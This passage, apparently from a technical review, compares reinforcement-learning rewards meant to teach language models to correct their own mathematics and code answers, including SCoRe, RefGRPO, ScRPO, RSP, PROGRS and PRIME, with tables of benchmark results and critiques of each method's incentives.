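When Kumar and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on wrong answers followed by right ones, its second answers were only 1.8 points more accurate than its first. When they added examples in which both answers were right, its first and second answers were equally accurate. The fine-tuned model also became better at correcting first answers that the original model had written, but worse at correcting its own. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model trains on its own current errors.

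Kumar and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning with a reward, r2, for the second answer alone. Both answers became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon learned to leave its answer unchanged most of the time. They call this "behaviour collapse". A model can do equally well on the training questions by correcting a poor first answer or by writing the best answer it can and then repeating it. Both earn r2 = 1, so the reward does not favour correction.

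The starting rates suggest a further reason. The untrained model corrected about 10% of its wrong answers but changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones, so the quickest way for it to raise r2 was to stop revising. A model that seldom revises then produces few corrections for training to reinforce.

### How SCoRe separates the two answers

Kumar and colleagues designed a method called SCoRe to prevent the collapse. It has two stages of reinforcement learning and uses only text that the model writes itself.

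In Stage I, the reward is still r2, but a strong penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. For mathematics, this penalty had ten times the weight of the ordinary penalty on drift. Because the model can't raise its reward by improving the first answer, it has to learn to improve on first answers that are often wrong. In the paper's tests, the model still changed its answers after this stage, whereas plain training had made such changes rare.

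In Stage II, the first answer receives r1 and the second receives r2 + a(r2 − r1), with a = 10. If every token had received the sum of the two rewards, r1 would have had a weight of −9. Kumar and colleagues instead credited each answer only with the reward from its own turn, so the first answer still earned more by being right. When they passed 80% of the later reward back to the first answer, with a = 1, the model collapsed again.

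With this choice, the bonus on average makes the second answer count 11 times as much, relative to both the first answer and the penalty for drift. The first answer is already fixed when the model writes its second, so subtracting 10 × r1 lowers the reward of every possible second answer by the same amount. Over many samples the subtraction cancels out and leaves 11 × r2. On average, the bonus therefore does not favour repairing a wrong answer over preserving a right one. Individual updates do differ, since a sampled repair earns 11 and a right answer changed to a wrong one earns −10, and this may affect how quickly the model learns.

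### What the bonus added

The table shows accuracy on the 500 MATH problems. Every row uses Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| Training | First answer (%) | Second answer (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 |
| Supervised, wrong answers followed by right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on a single answer | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |
| SCoRe without Stage I | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
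| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |

Revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward, which Kumar and colleagues report as an improvement of 15.6 points. Most of this improvement came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems on which it did so fell by 14.4 points, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose by only 1.2 points. Because the trained model had fewer wrong first answers to correct, the proportion it corrected rose by more, from about 10% to 14.5%.

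Removing the bonus lowered final accuracy by 1.8 points and left first-answer accuracy unchanged. That difference is 9 problems out of 500, and a second training run might not reproduce it. Stage I added 3.0 points. Even without the bonus, SCoRe did not collapse completely, so much of its success came from the order of training and from rewarding both answers.

Reinforcement learning on a single answer is the closest match to ordinary outcome training. It produced the most accurate first answers, at 61.8%. SCoRe's second answers were 2.6 points more accurate, but SCoRe had to generate a second full response to get them. Kumar and colleagues also compared the methods when each could sample 32 solutions per problem and take the most common answer. Sampling 32 independently raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 and revising each once raised it by 10.5.

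On programming, more of the gain came from repairing wrong answers. They trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of Python problems and tested it on HumanEval, a separate set of 164. After training, its second answers scored 12.2 points higher than its first, compared with 3.0 before, and the share of problems it repaired rose from 7.9% to 15.2%. They tested the effect of removing the bonus only on mathematics, so they did not measure how much it contributed on programming.

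SCoRe's model revised its answers in response to an instruction, and it revised each one exactly once during training. With up to ten attempts at test time, its accuracy rose slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off. The experiment shows how to make a requested revision useful, but it shows less about when a model should check its work unprompted.

### Scoring every attempt and every check

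Later work found that an outcome reward does not always cause collapse. In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a solution, judge it, and try again until they judged a solution correct. The models therefore chose how many attempts to make.

They first taught this pattern by supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 to 4,600 examples per model from the MATH training set. Each example contained up to four successive attempts, with more attempts for problems the model found harder. The wrong attempts came from the model's own responses, but they trained the model to reproduce only the judgments and the final correct solution.

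Models asked to check an answer usually solved the problem again and compared results. This was accurate overall but led them to approve too many wrong answers, so Ma and colleagues collected checks that examined the answer without re-solving the problem. With these checks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B caught 68% of its wrong first answers instead of 57%, but it also rejected more correct ones.

Two kinds of reinforcement learning then started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same set of about 10,000 problems. The outcome-level version gave the whole response +1 if its last solution was right and −1 otherwise. The process-level version scored every attempt and judgment by rule, giving +1 for each right attempt and each judgment that matched the truth. The algorithm compared each attempt or judgment with others that had the same history, such as one failed attempt followed by a correct judgment.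 Unlike an improvement bonus, the process-level reward credits a right first answer and gives no attempt credit for a later repair.

The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | After fine-tuning (%) | Outcome-level training (%) | Process-level training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.7 | 40.3 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 42.4 | 44.1 | 44.2 |
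| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.3 | 62.4 | 62.0 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that outcome-level training generally does better, because it lets a model explore without requiring every intermediate attempt to be right. The Llama result supports this, but the Qwen results are ties. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the outcome-level lead comes entirely from AMC 2023, a small competition set on which the two versions differed by three problems. Process-level training was ahead by an average of 0.75 points on the other six benchmarks. Ma and colleagues also report that process-level training did better when they applied both rewards to responses sampled in advance. This was true for Qwen2.5-Math-7B (61.6% against 61.2%) but not for Qwen2-7B-Instruct (44.1% against 44.3%).

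In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, process-level rewards raised the overall accuracy of the model's judgments of its own answers more than outcome-level rewards did. Outcome-level rewards consistently improved the share of wrong answers that the model caught and the share of approved answers that were right, both of which directly affect the final answer. Under both rewards, the model corrected more wrong first answers and changed fewer right ones to wrong.

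In Ma and colleagues' experiment, an outcome reward alone improved correction, whereas in the Gemini experiment it led the model to stop correcting. Ma and colleagues had already taught their models to revise, and they let the models stop after a correct first answer. Either difference might explain why their models kept correcting, but neither team tested the two separately. The whole procedure raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 35.6% to 62.4%, which is only 2.5 points above the 59.9% that its developer's own instruction-tuned version scored without any training in self-correction.

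### An improvement reward for programming

In *ReflexiCoder*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for improving its answer within a single response. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on programming problems for two epochs, with no supervised stage. A system prompt asked the model to reason, write a program, review it for bugs and write a revised program. During training, they scored every version by running it against tests. The model received no such feedback at test time. Qwen3-8B already wrote long reasoning before this training, so the experiment doesn't show what a base model would learn.

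A response in the wrong format gets no reward. Otherwise, the model is rewarded for a final program that passes every test and for each version that scores better than the one before. It loses reward when a revision makes the program worse or fails to improve a faulty one. An efficiency term rewards reaching a good result in few reviews, as well as the difference between the last and first scores. With one review, and ignoring the smaller term for gains between versions, a program that passes from the start gets about 2.5, while one that fails every test and is then fixed gets about 3.5. GRPO also applies this extra reward to the tokens of the first program.

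The table shows the percentage of problems solved on four benchmarks.

| Version | HumanEval | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 89.0 | 32.6 | 37.8 | 23.7 |
| Trained without the term for gains between versions | 93.3 | 34.7 | 39.2 | 34.1 |
| Trained without the efficiency term | 91.5 | 33.4 | 42.4 | 29.9 |
| Full reward, answering once | 94.5 | 35.0 | 52.2 | 37.3 |
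| Full reward, with review | 95.7 | 36.8 | 54.1 | 37.7 |

Although the reward was designed to teach correction, most of the improvement appears when the model answers only once. Without the system prompt, the trained model does not review its answer, but it still scores 14 points higher than Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench and CodeForces. Adding the review gains between 0.3 and 1.9 points on these four benchmarks. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared reasoning models before and after outcome training.

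Removing the reward term for gains between versions lowered the result on LiveCodeBench by 13 points but on BigCodeBench by only 0.3. That run kept the efficiency term, which still rewarded improvement over the first version.

Jiang and colleagues trained the same model with a pass-or-fail reward as an outcome-only baseline. It averaged 5.22 points less than ReflexiCoder on three harder benchmarks. The baseline lacked both the review format and the extra rewards, so the gap measures their combined effect.

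The trained model reviewed its work exactly once on all 164 HumanEval problems and on 1,139 of the 1,140 BigCodeBench problems. The reward explains this behavior, though Jiang and colleagues call it disciplined. The model could review up to five times without a penalty for excessive reviews, but the efficiency term is highest for a single review. The model learned to review once per problem, whether or not the problem needed it.

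### Charging for a review that changes nothing

To avoid this, some rewards penalize reflection that doesn't correct an error. *M3-AD* (2026), which trains models to find defects in photographs of industrial products, compares the model's judgment before and after it reflects. The model receives +1 if reflection corrects a wrong judgment, −1 if it makes a right judgment wrong, and −0.5 if it leaves the correctness unchanged.

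If a response without reflection receives zero reward under this rule, a model with no risk of spoiling its answer breaks even on reflection when it has a one-in-three chance of repairing that answer, since 1/3 × 1 = 2/3 × 0.5. Any risk of spoiling the answer raises this threshold, which is already much higher than the one an outcome reward sets. In the earlier mathematics tests, most models repaired fewer than one wrong answer in ten, so this rule would have discouraged nearly all reflection.

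*ReGRPO* (Zhang and Shou, 2026) applies a similar penalty to models that call software tools. When a tool call fails, the model writes a short diagnosis and tries a corrected call. The model receives a reward of 1 for success and a penalty that grows with the length of its diagnosis. A call that works the first time therefore earns more than a recovery, which removes the incentive to fail first.

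Their reported settings partly undo this. They add an optional training score worth up to 0.3, half of which is available only to responses that contain a diagnosis based on the actual failure. A first-time success can earn up to 1.15, while a recovery can earn up to 1.30 minus a penalty for the length of the diagnosis. The recovery can earn more if that penalty is below 0.15.

### Paying for an accurate self-assessment

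Training can also reward a model for noticing an error, whether or not it repairs it. Zhu (2026), in *Closing the Reflection Gap*, worked with models that write database queries in SQL. After the database returns results or an error message, the model states whether it thinks its answer is right. The method, RefGRPO, adds a bonus of 0.1 to the reward whenever this assessment is correct.

An outcome reward gives a model no steady signal about any check that can't change its answer, including a self-assessment made afterward. Zhu argues that such a reward damages self-assessment, because a model that fails and admits it receives a negative advantage, which discourages the admission along with the failed query. But a model that fails and claims success receives the same negative advantage, so the two effects cancel over many rollouts. The lack of a steady signal is enough to explain why self-assessment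 barely improves.

The bonus supplies that signal even when every rollout in a group is wrong and an outcome reward gives the model nothing to learn from. Suppose that all 16 rollouts fail and four include an admission of failure. Those four earn 0.1 and the rest earn 0. After GRPO rescales the rewards, each of the four has an advantage of 1.73, the same as if those four had been the only correct answers.

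Zhu trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on 4,660 problems for six epochs. The outcome-only baseline was a version of GRPO with the same data and training settings. RefGRPO used the bonus only for the first two-thirds of training, and neither method had a supervised stage. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, and each cell shows the outcome-only result, then the result with the bonus. The last column gives false alarms (right answers that the model labelled wrong) as a share of all the answers it labelled wrong.

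| Model and setting | Answers right (%) | Assessments right (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, one query | 62.9, 64.0 | 74.5, 76.0 | 30.9, 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, one query | 69.4, 70.2 | 76.6, 79.7 | 23.7, 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, up to six turns | 72.5, 72.9 | 75.8, 76.3 | 36.5, 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, up to six turns | 75.1, 76.5 | 76.2, 77.8 | 44.4, 7.7 |

False alarms fell sharply, but in the last row this was mostly because the model labelled fewer answers as wrong overall. Zhu also reports a combined score that gives a small credit for each answer labelled wrong, so the averages together show how often each model used that label. Of every 100 answers, the outcome-only 7-billion-parameter model labelled about 6.6 as wrong, and 3.9 of those were wrong. With the bonus, it labelled about 1.6 as wrong, nearly all correctly. Each model gave about 24 wrong answers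 per 100, so the share of errors flagged fell from roughly 15% to 6%. A model with several turns can retry an answer it doubts, and an error it fixed this way would not be counted. Even so, a larger share of the final wrong answers went unflagged with the bonus.

The bonus worked better when the model had one query. Zhu reports that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model caught 26.3% of errors after outcome-only training. With a constant bonus it caught 30.2%, and almost all the errors it flagged were real.

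In the six-turn setting, a larger, constant bonus of 0.2 improved the model's assessments of its answers but lowered accuracy by a point. Removing the bonus late in training gave the best accuracy. Zhu also continued training with the model's own assessment as the only reward. The model that had received the bonus improved from 67.1% to 69.9%, while the model trained only on outcomes improved from 68.3% to 68.8%. The outcome-only model soon judged almost every answer correct, so it had almost nothing to learn from.

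### Practising on collected errors

The first answer raises no incentive problem if the model practises correcting only answers that are already wrong. *ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) alternates between two kinds of training. In ordinary GRPO training, the model solves problems for an outcome reward, and some of its wrong answers go into an error pool. After every five training iterations, the model receives questions from the pool with its wrong solutions and a message that it failed. It then writes an analysis of what went wrong, followed by a corrected solution.

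The reward in this second stage is 1 if the corrected solution is right. Since r1 is always 0, the reward for improvement equals the reward for the final answer. Li and colleagues apply the update only to the tokens of the analysis. They aim to reinforce analyses that lead to a correct solution, rather than teach the model the answer to a particular question.

They took two models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and trained them on about 14,000 mathematics problems. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was as follows.

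| Training | 1.5-billion-parameter model (%) | 7-billion-parameter model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 74.6 |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 62.5 | 76.4 |
| DAPO, outcome reward | 63.6 | 76.7 |
| ScRPO | 64.8 | 77.8 |
| ScRPO without the difficulty filter | 63.7 | 76.6 |

ScRPO keeps only errors from problems that the model solves in between a third and two-thirds of its attempts. When Li and colleagues removed this filter (last row), accuracy fell by 1.1 and 1.2 points, to almost exactly the level of DAPO, the better of the two outcome-only methods. Without the filter, then, practice in correction added nothing over outcome-only training. The filter might help because correction works only on problems of moderate difficulty, or because concentrating on such problems helps any kind of training. An outcome-only run with the same filter would show which explanation is right.

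The models became better at the exercise itself. The smaller one corrected 8.4% of the errors in the pool at the start and 19.0% at its best, and the larger one went from 15.2% to 31.9%. But they were told in the message that each answer was wrong, so the training gave them no practice in deciding whether an answer needed correcting. In the benchmark tests, they were not told when they had made an error.

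## Step-level rewards that credit a repair

A bonus for a better second answer works because a program can check both answers. When a model makes and corrects an error in the middle of a solution, there is no second answer to compare with the first. Rewarding that correction requires a reward model that scores individual steps, and its designers have to decide how to score the steps after an error.

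### Scoring the steps after an error

As the first section explained, Gan and colleagues count a solution as valid again once its errors are repaired. Their reward model, RSP (Reasoning State Propagation), predicts two probabilities for each step. The break probability, αₜ, is the chance that step t makes a valid solution invalid. The repair probability, βₜ, is the chance that step t makes an invalid solution valid again. The score of step t is the probability that the solution is valid after it:

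pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)βₜ

The first term is the chance that the solution was valid and the step did not break it. The second is the chance that it was invalid and the step repaired it. Every solution starts out valid, so p₀ = 1.

The table applies the rule to the first four steps of the baker problem, with made-up probabilities. The last column shows the scores when the repair probability is always zero.

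| Step | Text | Break | Repair | Score | Score without repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 14 = 84 | 0.02 | – | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 84 − 27 = 54 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 54 ÷ 3 = 18 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 4 | Check, then 84 − 27 = 57 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

Step 3 divides correctly but uses the wrong number, so the score stays low. Before step 4 the solution is probably invalid (0.90), and the step probably repairs it (0.90), so the product of the two contributes 0.81 to the score. The remaining 0.10 comes from the chance that the solution was valid all along. A solution with no error would score about 0.98 at every step, so a model gains nothing by making an error in order to repair it.

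Without the repair term, the score can only fall, as in *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025). The reward for each step there is the logarithm of the probability, predicted by a reward model, that the step is not the first error. With the numbers above, the slip gets −2.30 and the repair gets −0.05. No step can get more than zero, so the repair can never make up for the slip. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, also count a solution as correct only if every step is correct, although they say that changing the definitions extends their method to solutions with backtracking.

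### What a recovered solution teaches the reward model

The repair term also affects how a reward model learns. Gan and colleagues trained RSP on a fifth of PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset from Lightman and colleagues, and on three times as many solutions labelled only by their final answer. Because the human labels stop at the first error, RSP has to learn about repairs largely from solutions that seem to go wrong and still end in the right answer.

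Suppose the reward model already recognises the baker's slip, and then trains on this solution with the label "right". Without a repair term, it can fit the label only by lowering its break probabilities, so it learns that 84 − 27 = 54 was probably fine. In the example, the gradient on the raw output that the model converts to the slip's break probability is 0.90 without the repair term and 0.005 with it. With the repair term, the largest gradient is 0.09, and it raises the repair probability at step 4.

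Labels from sampling have a similar problem, because a model may reach the right answer from a wrong step by correcting it. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, began with labels that count a step as correct if at least one of eight sampled continuations reaches the right answer. They then had a language model read the successful continuations, and counted any that explicitly corrected the step as failures.

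This made the labels agree better with human judgment. For solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.52 to 0.69. A reward model trained on the corrected labels averaged 44.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 30.4 for the original labels. The method marks the slip as wrong but does not penalise the repair, because continuations from step 4 will usually reach 19 without correcting that step.

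### How RSP scores real repairs

Gan and colleagues report scores for a solution that recovers from an error without any phrase such as "wait", so a count of reflective words would miss the repair. The problem asks for the sum of the whole numbers c, up to 20, for which an equation has rational roots. The solution needs odd numbers k with k² no greater than 161, but step 3 wrongly includes 13 and −13, whose square is 169. RSP gives this step a break probability of 0.57, and the score falls from 0.99 to 0.43. Step 4 works out c for each k, finds that k = 13 gives c = 22, and excludes that value because it is above 20. The repair probability is 0.81, and the score rises to 0.89.

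Another test of RSP used about 10,000 pairs of consecutive steps labelled by Qwen3-32B. Repair probabilities were generally higher when a solution became valid again than when it stayed invalid.

A step can have a high repair probability even when there was nothing to repair. RSP gave repair probabilities of 0.84 to 0.91 to steps in an error-free solution to a counting problem. This is consistent with the definition, since the repair probability describes what would happen if the solution were already invalid. To find actual repairs, a developer would have to multiply it by the probability that the solution was invalid, as the second term of the rule does. The product is 0.81 at step 4 of the baker problem and below 0.01 in the later steps of the error-free solution.

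The trained model also relies less on its running score than the example suggests. The rule can be rewritten as

pₜ = βₜ + κₜpₜ₋₁, where κₜ = 1 − αₜ − βₜ

so κₜ measures how much the previous score matters. Its median over RSP's predictions is 0.092. At a typical step, going from certainly invalid to certainly valid beforehand would raise the next score by only 0.09. RSP still reads all the earlier text when it predicts the two probabilities, but it seems to judge afresh at most steps whether the solution is valid. This resembles an ordinary process reward model more than the formula implies.

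### What the repair term adds

Gan and colleagues removed parts of RSP one at a time and tested each version in four ways. In best-of-N selection, the reward model picks one of several finished solutions, and in beam search it chooses which partial solutions to continue. The other two tests are ProcessBench and the average accuracy of a model after reinforcement learning with RSP's scores.

| Version of RSP | Best-of-N | Beam search | ProcessBench | Reinforcement learning |
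|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 65.4 |
| No repair term | 73.6 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 63.2 |
| Same marker token for break and repair | 73.5 | 69.7 | 63.5 | 63.8 |
| Ignores its representation from before the step | 73.5 | 70.1 | 64.2 | 62.3 |
| Outcome labels do not train earlier steps | 73.9 | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Step labels only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| Outcome labels only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 | 61.6 |

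Removing the repair term lowered every score, by 0.8 to 3.3 points. Beam search scores fell most, as expected if a reward model without the term discards partial solutions that have recovered. However, architecture changes not specific to repair had effects of similar size. In reinforcement learning, ignoring the representation from before the step lowered the score more (3.1 points) than removing the repair term did (2.2 points).

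In the last row, "outcome labels only" describes how Gan and colleagues trained the reward model. They still used its step scores to train the model that solves problems. Training with an outcome reward and no reward model is a separate baseline, which scored 63.0, higher than the 61.6 in the last row.

#### When RSP's scores take effect

For the reinforcement learning test, Gan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 8,000 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem. They used RSP's scores only when all eight rollouts were wrong, and the ordinary outcome reward otherwise.

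Suppose all eight rollouts on the baker problem fail, and one makes the slip, repairs it, and then divides 57 by 3 incorrectly. An outcome reward gives this group no signal. RSP's scores make the correct multiplication and the repair more likely, and the slip and the bad division less likely, because each step's score applies only to that step's tokens.

If any rollout in the group reaches 19, RSP has no effect, and a mistake in a successful rollout still earns as much credit as its repair. The repair term therefore affects only groups where every rollout fails, which are common only on hard questions. All eight rollouts fail in 17% of groups if the model solves the question 20% of the time, and in 66% if it solves it 5% of the time.

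The results fit this pattern. The full version averaged 65.4% over six benchmarks, against 63.0% for the outcome reward alone. All of the gain came from AIME, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 38.9%, while on the other five benchmarks it fell by an average of 0.2 points. Without the repair term, the average was 63.2%, almost the same as with the outcome reward alone.

Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to testing a reward for recovery, because it compares the same reward model with and without the repair term. But Gan and colleagues measured the trained model's accuracy, not how often it repaired its errors. The higher AIME score could also come from better feedback on hard questions, because a reward model that accounts for repairs scores every later step more accurately.

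### Partial credit for matching steps

A reward can score the steps of a solution without modelling repair. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with worked solutions. Their process reward compares the calculations in the model's response with those in the reference solution. A step earns 1 if its result is within 0.00001 of the expected one and 0 otherwise. The response's reward is the number of correct steps divided by the total number, with a penalty if the response has more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

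In the baker problem, the reference solution would have three steps, with results 84, 57 and 19. If the total counts the model's own steps, a response with no errors scores 3/3. A response that makes an error and repairs it writes 84, 54, 18, 57 and 19, so it scores 3/5, minus a penalty because five steps exceed the limit of 4.5. A response that stops at 18 scores 1/3. Repairing the error therefore scores higher than leaving it, but not by much, and the length penalty narrows the gap.

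This process reward is also a single number per response, so GRPO still gives every token in a response the same advantage. It mainly distinguishes between wrong responses. The model wrote five rollouts per question, and if it solves a question 10% of the time, all five are wrong in 59% of groups. In these groups, the process reward can still be higher for a response with two correct calculations than for one with none.

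The researchers also trained the model on mixtures of the two rewards. For some versions, they had a language model judge the reasoning on 45 test questions. The table shows the share of responses with logically sound reasoning and the average difference in number of steps from the reference.

| Training reward | Accuracy (%) | Sound reasoning (%) | Difference in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33.13 | 56 | 3.00 |
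| Outcome only | 53.75 | 40 | 3.64 |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30 | – | – |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.40 | – | – |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10 | 60 | 3.49 |
| Process only | 63.73 | 22 | 6.49 |

Accuracy was 10 points higher with the process reward than with the outcome reward. Palandye and colleagues say the untrained model answered without written reasoning, so part of the trained models' improvement over it may come from writing out the steps. Each result comes from one training run. The mixture with 10% process reward did worse than either reward alone, which they attribute to conflicting signals, but differences between runs could also explain it.

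The paper's abstract says that the process-only model wrote more valid steps than the outcome-only model and stayed closer to the reference length, but the paper's results show the opposite. The process-only model's reasoning was sound in 22% of its responses, against 40% for the outcome-only model, and its responses differed more in length from the reference. In GPT-4o's classification of the errors, the process-only model often contradicted itself, while the outcome-only model's errors were more often in derivations or arithmetic.

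Some of these contradictions could be recoveries. A response that gives 54 and later 57 for the same quantity contradicts itself, even if the second figure corrects the first. Palandye and colleagues describe the process-only model as sometimes straying from the correct calculation and then returning to it. They did not count how often the model repaired an error, so the experiment tests only whether more detailed feedback helps. The process reward also used more information than the outcome reward, because it included the intermediate results in the reference solutions.

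### Ranking wrong solutions

Step scores can mislead a model if they are high for solutions that end in a wrong answer. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) gives the example of a problem that asks for the largest value of a fraction in four variables. The model assumes that all four are equal and gets 3/4, but the right answer is about 0.81. The solution reads well and has a process score of 0.736, even though its central assumption is wrong.

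Their method, PROGRS, reduces this effect by subtracting the average score of the wrong rollouts from each wrong rollout's score. The average for this question was 0.643, so the wrong solution gets a bonus of only 0.093, and a wrong solution that scores below the average gets a negative one. PROGRS multiplies the result by a constant and adds it to the usual advantage from the final answer.

The paper presents this as a way to rank wrong rollouts without weakening the outcome reward, but the formula also changes the rewards of right ones. A right rollout keeps its full process score, so one that scored as highly as the wrong rollout above gets an extra 0.736. This bonus varies with the rollout's steps, so even when all the rollouts are right and the outcome part is zero, the model still learns to prefer those with higher process scores.

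PROGRS works against recovery in one respect. It averages step scores in groups of three and, to discourage unstable reasoning, lowers the average when the scores vary, as they do when a model repairs an error. Successive scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 average 0.63, but the adjustment lowers this to 0.37, whereas three steps that each score 0.63 keep their average.

The outcome-only baseline used DAPO, the GRPO variant that Qwen Pilot also used. The base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the training settings were the same. The table shows accuracy with 8 rollouts per question unless noted.

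| Training | MATH500 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) | Average of six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, outcome reward | 68.4 | 48.8 | 31.3 | 30.7 |
| DAPO, outcome reward, 16 rollouts | 69.7 | 52.0 | 32.0 | 31.5 |
| PROGRS | 74.9 | 59.0 | 35.1 | 35.6 |
| PROGRS without subtracting the average | 67.8 | 54.0 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| PROGRS without the penalty for variation | 71.8 | 50.5 | 33.5 | 32.5 |

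PROGRS beat the outcome-only baseline by 4.9 points on average with the same number of rollouts. Most of this advantage disappeared when Rezaei Ravari and colleagues stopped subtracting the average, and on MATH500 the model then did slightly worse than the baseline. The penalty for variation in the scores also raised accuracy, even though a repair also causes such variation. Perhaps few solutions contained successful repairs, or perhaps variation was usually a sign of poor reasoning.

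A version that gave each step its own reward scored 65.7% on MATH500, against 74.1% for PROGRS, both with 4 rollouts per question. The comparison does not isolate the effect of rewarding steps individually, because that version also lacked the adjustment for variation. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS scored 81.5% on MATH500, against 77.3% for the stronger outcome-only baseline, but it did worse than that baseline on AMC 2023 (57.0% against 66.0%).

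PROGRS adds more detailed feedback to an outcome reward. None of the comparisons measures whether the model repaired more of its errors, and the scoring rule gives more credit to a solution without errors than to one that contains an error and corrects it.

### Step rewards from outcome labels

PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues published in 2025 as *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, produces step rewards without any step labels. It builds on a result in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). In that method, the reward for a response y is

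r(y) = log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π_ref is a fixed reference model and π is a copy that developers train until r(y) predicts whether the answer is right. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the logarithm splits into a sum over the tokens. Adding up the terms for the tokens in a step gives a reward for that step.

Suppose the reference model gives "54" a probability of 0.40 after "84 − 27 =", and the trained copy gives it 0.20 because responses with 54 usually end in a wrong answer. The token's reward is then log(0.20/0.40) = −0.69. If the copy raises the probability of "57" in the check from 0.60 to 0.80, that token's reward is +0.29. The method can therefore reward a repair, but only as it rewards any text that tends to precede right answers. It does not separately estimate whether the solution is currently valid.

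*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes how PRIME uses these rewards. During reinforcement learning, PRIME keeps training the reward model on the same rollouts as the main model, with their outcome labels as the target. It combines the step rewards with the outcome reward to compute the advantages. The reward model learns from the same right-or-wrong labels that an outcome reward uses, so PRIME adds only an estimate of which tokens deserve the credit.

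That estimate is not very accurate at locating errors. Jia and colleagues trained several kinds of reward model on the same backbone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. PRIME's kind averaged 32.5 on ProcessBench, and their own method, which also needs only outcome labels, averaged 40.2. Both are far below the 65.8 that Gan and colleagues report for RSP, which used human step labels and a different backbone. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, adding step labels did not help PRIME's kind of model, but those labels came from sampling, which Xie and colleagues found unreliable.

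Zhang, Shan and colleagues compared PRIME with an outcome reward by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each. They also tested their own reward model, which has no repair term, and an ordinary process reward model that scores each step separately.

| Training reward | MATH500 (%) | MinervaMath (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | Average of six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 76.2 | 38.6 | 62.5 | 43.7 |
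| PRIME | 81.2 | 29.4 | 72.5 | 44.5 |
| Ordinary process reward model, no outcome reward | 71.6 | 36.3 | 57.5 | 36.9 |
| First-error reward model, no outcome reward | 77.8 | 40.0 | 67.5 | 48.5 |
| First-error reward model and outcome reward | 80.4 | 43.0 | 72.5 | 49.7 |

PRIME did better than the outcome reward on three benchmarks, worse on two and the same on one. Its average was less than a point higher, so this comparison gives little reason to prefer it. The first-error model treats a solution as permanently wrong after its first error, so it gives no credit for repairs. It still beat the outcome reward by 4.8 points without using outcome rewards at all, and that gain must come from something other than credit for repairs.

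In the same experiment, the reward from the ordinary process reward model rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the language model's responses filled with repeated text. DeepSeek had cited this risk when it chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning. The first-error model avoided the collapse, which Zhang, Shan and colleagues attribute to its linking the step rewards to the final answer.

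During training with the first-error model, phrases such as "rethink" and "let's check" became steadily more common per thousand tokens. Zhang, Shan and colleagues take this as a sign that their reward encourages self-reflection. If the model did learn to reflect more, it did so without any reward for repairing errors. But they counted only the phrases, which doesn't show whether the model repaired its errors.

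## Training cost and answer length

In this dispute, efficiency can mean how much training a model needs to reach a given accuracy, measured in rollouts, steps, computing time or labelled examples. It can also mean how many tokens the trained model uses per answer. A developer pays for training once but pays for tokens every time someone uses the model, and a method can improve one without the other. PROGRS, the step-scoring method of Rezaei Ravari and colleagues, averaged 34.4% on six benchmarks with 4 rollouts per question, while an outcome reward with 16 rollouts averaged 31.5%. PROGRS's answers were only slightly shorter, averaging 974 tokens against 1,002 when both methods used 8 rollouts.

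### The cost of the scoring model

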